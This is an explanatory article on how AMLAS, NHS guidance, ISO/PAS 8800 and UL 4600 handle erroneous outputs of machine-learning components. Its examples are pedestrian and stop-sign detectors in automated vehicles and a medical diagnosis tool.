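The guidance's remark about misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 or 30 appears in a note about measurement. Developers usually cannot measure risk directly on a model, so they have to translate safety into quantities they can count. A team could set a separate limit for signs that the model reads as a higher speed. The guidance doesn't write such a requirement, but it does compare errors by type in an example from eye medicine, where a model sorts patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation. The model called an urgent case routine 13 times, compared with 20 times for one of the eight specialists who judged the same cases, though this does not show how the two compare on other errors.

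These requirements come from hazards that engineers already knew about, so AMLAS also requires a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, which may reveal new failure modes. The team must report these to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who may then change a hazard's risk rating. If the model could behave dangerously in a way that nobody could have identified at system level, the team must write a requirement that prevents it.

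For example, suppose each pixel covers 3 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, and the detector places a standing pedestrian 5 pixels too far left in one frame and 5 pixels too far right in the next. Both boxes meet the position requirement. But if the car takes 20 frames a second and calculates speed from successive boxes, the pedestrian seems to have moved 30 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, or 6 metres per second. The planner may then treat a man waiting at the kerb as if he were running away from the road. Checking boxes one at a time will not reveal this error, so the team needs a requirement on how much the box may jump between frames.

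The guidance has no instructions for carrying out the analysis. York's online Body of Knowledge has a page on the subject, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations*. It mentions false positives and false negatives as possible deviations, but its practical guidance is "To be determined". For now, teams will probably have to borrow guidewords such as "late" and "omission" from ordinary software analysis.

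### The erroneous behaviour log

A detector that only just meets the presence requirement is wrong 7 times in 100, and each mistake may endanger someone on the crossing. At the deployment stage, the team therefore has to design the system to stay acceptably safe despite the wrong outputs they predict, which they record in the erroneous behaviour log.

The log has to describe erroneous outputs in enough detail for someone to decide how the system should respond. The team first predicts these outputs from internal tests and verification, and can improve the predictions by testing the integrated system. Hawkins and colleagues also require the team to log erroneous inputs and erroneous internal states of the model. The team does not have to log violated assumptions, such as driving at night with a model developed for daylight, but the system has to monitor the important assumptions and reduce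 the risk when they are violated.

The guidance offers examples for three of these four:

| What goes wrong | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model is wrong about a pedestrian in a single frame | Go by the majority of several consecutive frames |
| Input | Another object briefly hides a pedestrian | Ignore the disappearance if it lasts only a few frames |
| Model state | None given | None given |
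| Assumption | The light falls below the level specified for the car | Hand control back to the driver |

In AMLAS, "erroneous input" has a wide meaning that includes noise from other components, deliberate interference, and difficulties caused by complex surroundings. For example, when a van hides a pedestrian, the camera works correctly and the image is accurate, but it lacks information the model needs. An engineer who looked only for broken sensors would miss this case.

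The response to the hidden pedestrian assumes that people do not vanish, so it protects only people the detector has already found. The detector may never have drawn a box around a child who runs out from between two parked cars. The team needs a separate entry for this case, with a different response, such as braking when the radar picks up something that the detector does not.

A monitor of model states might look for patterns of neuron activity that never occurred in training. The guidance describes tools that examine neuron activity, but only for testing a model before deployment. Someone would still have to show that unusual activity is associated with wrong outputs, or the car would brake for no reason.

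AMLAS is somewhat unclear about what the log should contain. It defines the log in terms of predicted errors but also instructs the team to monitor the system in operation and log the errors that occur. It would be sensible to record both kinds and compare them, since an unpredicted error in operation is direct evidence that the predictions were incomplete. AMLAS sets no format for the log and doesn't call for the severity or frequency of errors, so two teams could produce very different logs for the same detector.

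### What the deployment argument claims

The last argument pattern in AMLAS has the top claim that the component still meets its allocated safety requirements after deployment. One branch concerns integration and relies on tests of the system in a defined set of operational scenarios. The other concerns operation, where the team has to show that the observed behaviour continues to meet the requirements and that the system's design can cope with the erroneous behaviour in the log. For the design, they make two more claims:

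- Monitoring will identify any logged behaviour that could violate a safety requirement, if it occurs.
- The system will respond acceptably, for example by using a redundant component or by continuing in a safe but more limited way.

Both claims depend on the log being complete, because a monitor that catches every predicted error may miss one that nobody predicted. The pattern therefore asks for a justification that the team has identified enough of the erroneous behaviours. Like an assumption in Goal Structuring Notation, a justification needs no supporting evidence, so a reviewer could accept a sentence about experienced staff and a thorough workshop. Here too, a claim supported by data would be better. If the last 10,000 kilometres of trial driving produced no new kinds of error, the log may be nearly complete, but five new kinds would show that it is not. A monitor can also miss an error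 that is in the log. For example, it would not catch the missed child between the parked cars if it received only the detector's empty list.

### Outputs that meet every requirement and are still dangerous

A model that has passed all its tests can still produce two kinds of dangerous output. The first is a miss within the permitted 7%, an ordinary error that the team should have planned for in the log. The second is an output that violates no requirement, like the EA mode of Smith and colleagues. This second kind shows that the requirement itself was wrong, and AMLAS has no category for it.

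The pedestrian example contains a possible case. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and the car judges a person's distance by how far below the horizon their feet appear. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the feet of someone 50 metres away are about 47 pixels below the horizon. If the box is 5 pixels too high, the feet appear only 42 pixels below it, and the car calculates a distance of 56 metres. A person in the middle of the crossing would then appear well beyond it, though the box is within the required 5 pixels. The same error sideways would shift the person's calculated position by only 15 centimetres.

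In AMLAS, the team should discover this when they validate the ML safety requirements, before they train the model. The argument pattern has separate claims that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements and that those requirements faithfully express what the system needs from the component. The misplaced pedestrian refutes only the second claim. Hawkins and colleagues name expert review and simulation as the usual evidence for that claim. In a simulation, the team builds a system that obeys the requirements and observes what happens. A simulated detector with no errors obeys the requirements, and the car will stop every time, so the team has to give the detector the largest errors that the requirements allow, in the worst direction.

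Tightening the allowed error in the box's position would not help much. To keep the distance error below a metre, the box would have to be accurate to within about one pixel vertically, which is more than a detector can be expected to achieve. The team would do better to measure distance with another sensor, so the failed validation leads to a change in the car's design.

If validation misses the problem, the integration tests may still catch it, because they test the car against the safety requirements for the whole system. A car that drives towards an occupied crossing fails such a test even if every bounding box was within 5 pixels.

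On the road with the removed lane markings, the requirement to measure the distance to the line may have been translated correctly, but the description of the environment may omit roadworks, or the labels may count old lines as valid. AMLAS has checks for both, because it requires the team to describe the environment and validate the accuracy of the data. But the pattern assumes that the requirements given to the component are right, and leaves the evidence for that to the safety case for the whole system.

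This approach is more useful for repairs than a fourth or fifth category of error, because the team learns which document to correct, but it is less useful for finding the problem. Smith and colleagues at least make engineers ask whether an accurate output could be hazardous, while a team that follows AMLAS has to think of the question during validation or the analysis of outputs.

### What changed in 2025

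*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a later journal account of AMLAS that uses a road-sign detector as its example. In the deployment stage, it replaces the erroneous behaviour log with a deployment assumptions log under the same identifier, [DD]. The new log covers the expected hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs, and how the system will detect that it has left its safe scope. The team then compares these assumptions with the actual platform. For instance, if the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely, the team has to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

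The new deployment argument covers differences between the assumed and actual platform, integration tests, and a process for managing violated assumptions throughout the system's life, but it has no claim about predicted wrong outputs. Paterson and colleagues do not explain the omission, but they regard system-level safety assessment as outside the scope of AMLAS, and deciding how a car should react to a missed pedestrian is largely a system-level matter. The new log is more precise about software and hardware. However, a team that uses only this version could fail to consider how the system copes when the model is wrong while every assumption holds, so it would be wise to keep the old log as well.

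Online monitoring now addresses wrong outputs by comparing the component's performance in use with its safety requirements. If performance is too low, the system switches to another component or mode. However, nobody labels the images on the road, so the car cannot calculate the detector's accuracy and has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreements between the detector and the radar. Paterson and colleagues list developing suitable monitoring among their open questions.

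Offline monitoring checks for changes that cast doubt on the requirements themselves. The example is a system that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in hospitals revealed a hazardous condition that the designers had not identified: "True positive classification but under-annotated tissue map". According to *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025), the system classifies a digital slide of tissue as benign or suspicious, and for a suspicious slide it also displays a map that fogs out the areas it treats as harmless. In the hazardous condition, the system correctly classifies a slide containing cancer as suspicious, but the map fogs out some of the cancer. A pathologist who trusts the map may underestimate how far the cancer extends.

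The developers had trained the model only on the diagnosis for each whole slide, so that they didn't have to mark the cancer pixel by pixel. The training data therefore contained no reference value for judging a map wrong. The danger also depends on when the pathologist sees the map. US regulators approved the detection software for checking a diagnosis that the pathologist has already made, while its European and UK markings also allow use during the examination, which is how the hospitals in the study by Jia and colleagues used it. The discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis, on which the first stage of AMLAS depends. The engineers again had to revisit the requirements because of an accurate but dangerous output, this time after deployment.

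York's website does not mention the new log. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page still offers the methodology with a software tool from May 2022, which is three years older than the journal article, so a safety case that refers to AMLAS should state which version the team followed.

### Wrong outputs in healthcare

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, keeps the AMLAS process and adds advice for medical products. It warns that a model with high performance may still be unsafe, for example if it recognises the typical form of a disease but misses its rare variants. It therefore advises manufacturers to use several performance measures, explain why they chose each one, and include unusual cases in the data.

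They also have to weigh missed patients against false alarms. Suppose that 100 people in a screening programme of 10,000 have a disease. A model that finds 90% of them and correctly clears 95% of the healthy people misses 10 patients and raises 495 false alarms. With a lower cut-off, it might find 95% and clear 90%, missing 5 patients and raising 990 false alarms. Whether 5 more diagnoses are worth 495 more false alarms depends on what follows a positive result, such as a blood test or an operation. NHS Digital gives no general answer and recommends involving clinicians from the start.

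Some of the supplement's advice concerns problems with outputs that accuracy figures don't measure. A correct diagnosis that a doctor cannot interpret may still lead to the wrong treatment, so manufacturers should consider whether each product needs an explainability requirement. AMLAS allows this, because teams can add other kinds of requirement to those for performance and robustness. The supplement also calls for explicit attention to bias against particular groups of patients.

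A model can also get worse as patients and diseases change, a form of dataset shift that NHS Digital calls data drift. Manufacturers should write a safety requirement for this drift and satisfy it at the deployment stage. A model given unfamiliar data should still be able to make a prediction or give a safety warning. The manufacturer is not always in the hospital to notice the decline, so it and the hospital have to agree in advance who monitors the model, who may change it, and what staff should do when it fails.

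## How ISO/PAS 8800 separates functional insufficiencies from faults

A team that follows AMLAS asks which requirement a wrong output violates. Car makers also have to ask why the output was wrong, because the cause determines which safety standard applies. If a damaged memory chip made a detector miss a stop sign, engineers use ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. If the detector worked as designed but had learned from too few images of signs against a low sun, they use ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

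ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI in mass-produced vehicles. Although PAS stands for "publicly available specification", ISO sells the 172-page document and gives away only the scope, introduction and table of contents. For several clauses, the best public evidence of their content comes from engineers who have quoted or restated them.

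### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that engineers usually take malfunctioning behaviour to mean random hardware faults and systematic errors. Radiation can cause a random hardware fault by flipping a bit in the memory that stores the detector's parameters. An example of a systematic error is a program that swaps the width and height of every image before the detector receives it, which distorts every image in every car until someone corrects the program.

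ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), including reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a lane-keeping assistant steers, and hazards from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system that works as its developers built it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on errors in automated driving, divides these shortcomings into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. The car that followed the traces of old lane markings had an insufficiency of specification, because nobody had written down what it should do at roadworks. A detector that rarely finds signs against a low sun has a performance insufficiency.

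A triggering condition is the combination of circumstances that exposes such a shortcoming. The detector always has its weakness, but the weakness matters only when the car drives west towards a stop sign at sunset.

Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing training images a dormant fault. The mechanism is the same in ISO 21448, but car engineers reserve "fault" for defects of the kind that ISO 26262 covers. The choice between "insufficiency" and "fault" therefore indicates which standard applies but reveals little about how the mistake spreads through the car.

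### The three sources in the scope

ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". An AI element can be the trained model or the larger AI system around it. The introduction assigns malfunctions to adapted clauses of ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies to extended concepts from ISO 21448, so output insufficiencies fall under the ISO 21448 concepts, and systematic errors and random hardware errors fall under the ISO 26262 clauses.

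ISO's free pages do not define "output insufficiency". The term seems to mean the inadequate output itself, while a functional insufficiency is the lasting shortcoming that causes it. For example, a sign detector's weakness in low sun is a functional insufficiency, and the empty list of signs it sends one evening because of that weakness is an output insufficiency.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 does not cover. ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings, derived from sensors and processing algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The controller does not depend on such awareness, so it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar case, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Because the model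 involves no complex sensors, the study needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

A model that estimates battery charge can have a functional insufficiency without malfunctioning. If its developers trained it on new batteries, it might overestimate the charge in an old one and leave a driver without power on a motorway. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 doesn't apply to this model, so before 2024 this kind of error could easily fall outside both standards.

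ISO accepts that ISO 26262 is sufficient for certain AI technologies. These correspond to Class I in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions across industries. ISO/PAS 8800 draws on that report but does not explicitly use its classes.

### From triggering condition to AI error

Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 contains the error model. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026), a workshop paper by NVIDIA engineers, quotes the central part of clause 6.7.1, in which a triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency" and so causes an AI error. This error can then spread from one component to others. The paper describes the whole chain, from the triggering condition to hazardous behaviour.

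In the low-sun case, the sun is the triggering condition, the detector's weakness is the functional insufficiency, and the missed sign is the AI error. The next component's list of objects around the car then has no stop sign on it. A flipped bit in one of the detector's parameters can produce the same sequence. The change may have almost no effect on most images, and the detector may miss a sign only when its output depends heavily on that parameter.

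The term "AI error" covers the result whether a fault or an insufficiency caused it, and an engineer who sees only an empty list of detections cannot tell which it was. Replaying the image helps. If the same software finds the sign on a second computer, the first computer probably has a hardware fault. If the software misses the sign again, the team can run the model in the program used to train it. If the model finds the sign there, someone probably made a mistake when moving it to the car. If it still misses the sign, the trained model itself is probably insufficient.

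Clause 6.7.2 is titled "Root cause classes" and clause 6.7.3 is titled "Error classification based on the safety impact". ISO's free preview contains only these titles, and the categories under them are not public. Priyadershi and colleagues cite clause 6.7.2 as one basis for their rule that an accident investigation should distinguish root causes from symptoms, but they acknowledge that the clause only implies this rule.

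Burton, a member of the group that drafted the specification, had published a causal model of his own almost three years earlier. It is the fullest free account of the thinking behind the clause, though ISO may have changed the details. It has these steps:

1. The training data or the model's architecture has a limitation, perhaps because the developers knew too little about the inputs the model would meet, or because the inputs have changed since training.
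2. The trained model therefore has an insufficiency.
3. A triggering condition in the input uncovers it, and the model gives an erroneous output.
4. A post-processing step, such as a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, fails to compensate for the output.
5. The ML system can now take an unsafe action, which Burton calls a safety-related failure.

A wrong output that the plausibility check catches never becomes a safety-related failure. A team can therefore reduce risk by improving the model or what comes after it. Burton notes that a software or hardware fault in the computer that runs the model could start a similar chain, but he leaves that chain to ISO 26262.

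### How much error makes an insufficiency

Every trained detector misses some signs, so a team needs a limit beyond which its performance is insufficient. Burton expresses this limit with two conditions. The assumption A(i) holds when the input i is one that the system should be able to handle, such as an image with a stop sign less than 60 metres away. The guarantee G(i, M(i)) holds when the model's output M(i) is acceptable for that input. Ideally, G would hold for every input that satisfies A. Since nobody can prove this for a realistic system, Burton follows ISO 21448 in asking for a probability:

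P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

The acceptance criterion, AC, is the lowest tolerable probability that G holds when A holds. The team measures the failure rate λ by dividing the number of test inputs where A holds but G does not by the number where A holds. The system passes if the estimated probability, 1 − λ, is greater than AC. The calculation weights every test image equally, so the images should match the variety and proportions of scenes on the road.

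As an invented example, suppose a team sets AC at 0.95 and tests a detector on 1,000 images of stop signs, half of them against a low sun. The detector misses 5 of the 500 ordinary signs and 100 of the 500 against the sun, so the miss rate λ is 10.5% and the detector fails. But if only 2% of the signs on a real route appear against a low sun, the expected miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%, and the detector passes. On an east–west commuter road where the share is 30%, the rate is 6.7% and the detector fails.

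The same trained model can thus be sufficient on one road and insufficient on another, whereas a hardware fault such as a flipped bit is a defect on both. A name for the cause does not convey this difference. Burton's guarantees can also limit how errors are distributed across kinds of input and how many may occur in a row, so a team could set a separate limit for low sun, where the detector still misses one sign in five.

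The 2% and the 30% from the route data determine the result, but they are the least certain numbers in the calculation. Burton stresses that nobody can fully describe how often each condition occurs in something as complex as public traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

### Requirements that restrict wrong outputs

In clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, teams turn safety requirements from the rest of the car into requirements for the AI system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, restates many of the specification's rules in a worked example about stop signs. Hawkins is the lead author of AMLAS and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work on the subject.

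According to his restatement, each refined requirement must either trace back to a safety requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address a triggering condition or a possible root cause of an insufficiency. The team must also justify why the refined requirements are adequate. For the detector above, a limit of 5% on misses in low sun would address the triggering condition, and a minimum number of low-sun training images would address the root cause.

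These requirements can grow after the car is on sale. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends deriving them partly from functional insufficiencies identified during operation.

Clause 9.5.4, "Restricting the occurrence of AI output insufficiencies", is in the part on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The limits it sets are not public, but Priyadershi and colleagues report that it lists counterfactual analysis as a technique, in which an engineer changes one condition and checks whether the output changes. The team could take an image in which the detector missed a sign, remove the glare, and run the detector again. If the detector now finds the sign, the glare contributed to the miss. If it still misses the sign, faded paint or an unusual angle may be responsible, and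 adding low-sun images to the training set might not help.

### Tracing causes in the safety analysis

Clause 13 covers safety analysis. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require teams to identify the AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies in the cause-and-effect chain. ISO describes its analysis as focused on insufficiencies, which makes sense because ISO 26262 already has methods for faults. One part of the clause starts from test results, and another lists techniques.

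One of those techniques is the causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect. Suppose a detector misses more signs when the windscreen wipers are on. The wipers could be blocking the camera, or rain could be both blurring the image and leading the driver to use the wipers. In a network for the second explanation, arrows run from rain to wipers and from rain to missed signs, but no arrow runs from wipers to missed signs. The team can test this by comparing rainy images taken with and without wipers. If the miss rate is the same, the wipers are not causing the misses, and moving the camera away from them would not reduce them.

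An annex to the specification gives an example of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method in which engineers model how a system is controlled, identify commands that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. STPA suits functional insufficiencies because it doesn't assume that a component has failed. An engineer can start with "the planner does not command braking at a stop sign" and then consider whether the detector missed the sign even though it had no fault.

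Priyadershi and colleagues argue that popular tools for explaining AI outputs cannot supply the evidence that clause 13 requires. SHAP, the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining self-driving systems, ranks input features by their contribution to an output. A ranking does not show how one factor leads to another, so it cannot trace a causal chain. In one of their cases, brightness caused a failure, but SHAP ranked it eighth. They scored six methods against 19 criteria that they derived from AMLAS and three ISO documents, and concluded that teams need causal methods for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents.

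Their conclusion depends on how one reads the standards. They read a demand for causes as a demand to predict what would happen if someone intervened, and they accept that a looser reading would favour no particular method. They also score only the type of output, so a causal diagram with the wrong arrows scores the same as a correct one.

In their own experiment, they disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways. The causal diagram that their software learned linked only added brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the car's planned path. It left out fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor, although a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven disturbances. When they tried to identify the disturbance from signals further along in the system, they were right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common one. So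 a team can follow clause 13 with a method of the right type and still overlook a triggering condition as common as rain. It should also use simple comparisons, which at least show that rain has an effect.

### A mislabelled training set

Mislabeled training data is a good test case for the boundary between functional insufficiencies and faults. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images in a detector's training set show a stop sign half covered in snow with the label "no sign", and the detector learns to ignore such signs.

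There is a good case for calling this a systematic fault. As with a bug in a program, people made a mistake during development, every car with this model has the same weakness, and only a change in development will remove it. But it could also be called an insufficiency, because the training software and the computer worked correctly, the model does what it learned from its examples, and the problem appears only in snow.

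ISO/PAS 8800 tends to treat errors in data as insufficiencies rather than faults. Hawkins reports that it requires safety analyses of the data to identify "dataset insufficiencies", their root causes and their potential to violate the AI system's safety requirements. In his example, one of the data requirements is a rule about drawing boxes around partly hidden signs. By contrast, ISO 26262 has to cover random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". "Classic" presumably refers to faults found in ordinary software, which would leave labelling mistakes to ISO/PAS 8800.

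The classification is harder if one asks how the labels came to be wrong.

| Origin of the 50 wrong labels | Most natural classification |
|---|---|
| Tired annotators overlooked signs under snow | Dataset insufficiency |
| Instructions told annotators to skip signs that are half covered | Insufficiency of specification |
| A conversion program deleted the labels of partly covered signs | Systematic fault in a software tool |
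| A failing disk on the development server damaged the labels | Hardware fault outside the car |

The detector could be identical in all four cases, so the classification depends on the project's history, and an investigator could not determine it from the car alone. ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on confidence in development software. A team might deal with the conversion program under that clause, but the program's effect on the detector would still belong in the analysis of the data.

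Whether a team classifies an error as a fault or an insufficiency affects the evidence it collects. Engineers deal with software bugs through careful development, reviews and tests, and remove the bugs they find, normally without assigning them a probability. For an insufficiency, they measure how often it causes a wrong output and compare the result with an acceptance criterion. That measurement works only if the test labels are correct. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the labels would also omit the sign, and the detector's miss would count as a success. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the verification data, which avoids this problem.

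His example also includes random checks of the labels, which may not catch a small, concentrated mistake. If a reviewer checks 500 of the 50,000 images at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 wrong labels is among them. But if the training set contains only 200 images with snow, the reviewer could check all 200 and find every wrong label. Whatever the team calls the cause, the reviewer can use the triggering condition to decide which images to check. The team should then correct both the labels and whatever produced them, since a faulty conversion program would otherwise keep deleting labels.

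### Who decides whether an AI error is dangerous

Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. They are done for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving. The AI team can establish that its detector misses one in five signs when the sun is behind them, but ISO/PAS 8800 contains no method for deciding whether this endangers anyone.

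For example, the same detector could go into two cars, showing a stop-sign symbol to an attentive driver in one and telling an automated system where to brake in the other. A missed sign is the same AI error in both, but only the second car will drive into the junction because of it. The vehicle engineers have to make this distinction because they know what the detector is for. Under ISO 26262, they rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it, and these ratings determine how strict the requirements are. A team needs this information from them to classify errors by safety impact under clause 6.7.3, whatever categories the clause uses.

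The vehicle analysis also determines whether the specification applies. The specification is relevant wherever the AI could foreseeably be given safety requirements, either because it performs the function or because it acts as a safety mechanism for something else. If the vehicle engineers wrongly conclude that drivers will never rely on the dashboard symbol, they will give the detector no safety requirements, and nobody will have a reason to look for its insufficiencies.

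*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division of work, arguing that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. This has not happened for Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. A detector team can test a target such as "miss no more than one sign in 1,000" but not a requirement such as "the car shall be safer than a careful driver", and ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to get from the requirement to the target.

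The objection is fair, but it also applies to AMLAS. A document for AI components can hardly analyze the whole vehicle. The danger is that a team completes every step in ISO/PAS 8800 and presents the result as proof that the car is safe, when it shows only that the detector meets targets someone else chose.

### Reporting known insufficiencies

The AI team can't judge the danger alone, so it has to tell the vehicle engineers what it knows. Hawkins lists two cases that the team must identify and report to the developers of the surrounding system. Either the AI system doesn't fully conform to its safety requirements, or it meets them only in a limited part of the input space (the full range of inputs it may receive). The result is a document that lists known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur.

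Hawkins describes the input space in two ways. The semantic input space is the set of situations, such as kinds of weather and road, in which the car must operate safely. The syntactic input space is the form of the data, such as the size and resolution of images. A report on the low-sun detector would therefore need more than an overall miss rate of 1.4%. For example, it could give a miss rate of 20% for signs within 10 degrees of the sun and 1% for other signs.

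The vehicle engineers can act on this report. They can have the car calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its direction of travel, and slow down or rely on a map when the sun is low. A similar report about signs half covered in snow would be less useful, because the car cannot tell that it is approaching such a sign unless it detects the sign, which is what it fails to do. The engineers would have to use a broader condition that the car can recognise, such as any road after recent snowfall, and accept that the car will often slow down unnecessarily.

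The report resembles the erroneous behaviour log in AMLAS, but it focuses on the conditions in which the requirements fail. Conditions are easier to compare with the operational design domain, so the vehicle engineers can exclude dangerous ones from it. Neither record can include an insufficiency that nobody has found. In Priyadershi and colleagues' experiment, a team relying only on the causal diagram would not have reported fog or rain.

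### The coming revision

ISO published the specification in December 2024 and moved it to stage 90.92 on 10 February 2026. In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, this stage means that a published document has been reviewed and ISO has decided to repeat an earlier phase, so ISO will revise the specification. The 2024 edition remains published in the meantime.

The order of events in ISO's listings suggests that the committee is continuing the revision as full International Standards instead of publicly available specifications, although the listings don't explain the change. On 3 March 2026, ISO received a proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) as an International Standard. On 16 March, the proposal for a publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, reached stage 00.98, "Proposal for new project abandoned". ISO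 has also abandoned the proposal for a matching Part 1. On 7 October, it registered the International Standard project for Part 2 and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) in the committee's work programme.

Part 1 will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. Part 2 will set general requirements that do not depend on the AI technology or its application, and later parts can refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Both are at stage 20.00, the start of preparation, so the committee still has to write them and put them to a vote. In June 2026, the same working group also began two technical reports, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and one on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles.

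The scope for the new series mentions only "AI errors", whereas an earlier description of the 2024 project referred to "insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour" and the published text has three sources of undesired behaviour. The shorter scope fits clause 6.7.1, where faults and insufficiencies both result in an AI error. A team would not have to classify a mislabelled training set before knowing whether the standard covers it, but would still need the distinction to choose its evidence. Part 1 may define the terms differently, so a safety case that relies on "output insufficiency" should cite the 2024 edition by its year.

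## How UL 4600 makes a safety case answer for perception errors

A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 can report that its detector misses stop signs against a low sun, but the vehicle engineers decide whether this is dangerous. UL 4600, which is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, covers the whole vehicle, so a team that follows it has to do both jobs. UL 4600 uses the term "item" for the thing under assessment, which includes the vehicle and anything else its safety relies on, such as a route planner running in a data centre.

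Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who also worked for the safety firm Edge Case Research, was the lead technical contributor. The third edition, which added self-driving trucks, came out in March 2023, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a notice from the publisher, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). The American National Standards Institute's shop page, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026. Anyone who registers can read that edition online for free (ULSE, 2026).

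### A standard for arguments

UL 4600 lets a company use any sensors and software, but the company has to argue that the result is safe. The standard sets no limit on how many stop signs a detector may miss, and UL Standards & Engagement describes it as having no pass/fail criteria for performance and no levels of acceptable risk. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, where he compared UL 4600 to a standard for infusion pumps that helps manufacturers avoid overlooking possible hazards.

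The standard also lets the company choose its own methods. It requires some documents, including a hazard log, but according to ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), any reasonable way of listing the hazards can be acceptable. The order of the clauses does not indicate which task comes first.

A typical clause has a short requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. Each element has one of four grades. A team must address every mandatory element and may skip a required element only if it cannot apply to the vehicle. The team may depart from a highly recommended element if it gives its reasons, and recommended elements are optional.

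For example, prompt element 6.1.1.3.a, which is highly recommended, covers adding up the item's risks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a paper Koopman co-wrote, points out that UL 4600 applies the idea of acceptable risk to the item as a whole rather than to each risk by itself. Suppose a company accepts 10 serious crashes per billion kilometres and has identified five hazards, one of them a missed stop sign. If it allowed each hazard up to 3 crashes, five hazards at 2.5 each would all pass, but together they would cause 12.5. To meet its overall limit, the company could reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce, so the number of stop signs its detector may miss depends partly on how good its brakes are.

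The company also chose the figure of 10. In UL 4600, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. The 2024 paper notes that this gives the people who write the case a good deal of latitude. The standard doesn't cover what society should accept or how to compare the severity of different accidents. An assessor can ask the company to justify the 10 but has no official number to compare it with.

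### Missed objects and false alarms

Section 8 of UL 4600 contains the clauses on sensing, perception and machine learning. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) examined the draft on which the standard's committee voted in December 2019. They report that clause 8.4.1 requires at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. The draft is a good guide to the first edition, since the catalogue entry for Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) describes the vast majority of the content as identical. However, the second edition (March 2022) revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in Section 8 and for faults, hazards and risks in Section 6, so the draft is a less reliable guide to the current text.

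Both rates are easy to calculate for the invented sign classifier. It raised 11 false alarms in 900 images without a stop sign, so its false positive rate is 1.2%. The false positive rate is harder to define for a detector that searches a whole video, because nobody can count the places in a street where there is no stop sign. A team can report false alarms per image, per hour or per kilometre instead, but an assessor can compare one team's figure per image with another's figure per hour only if both teams also report how many images their cameras take per hour.

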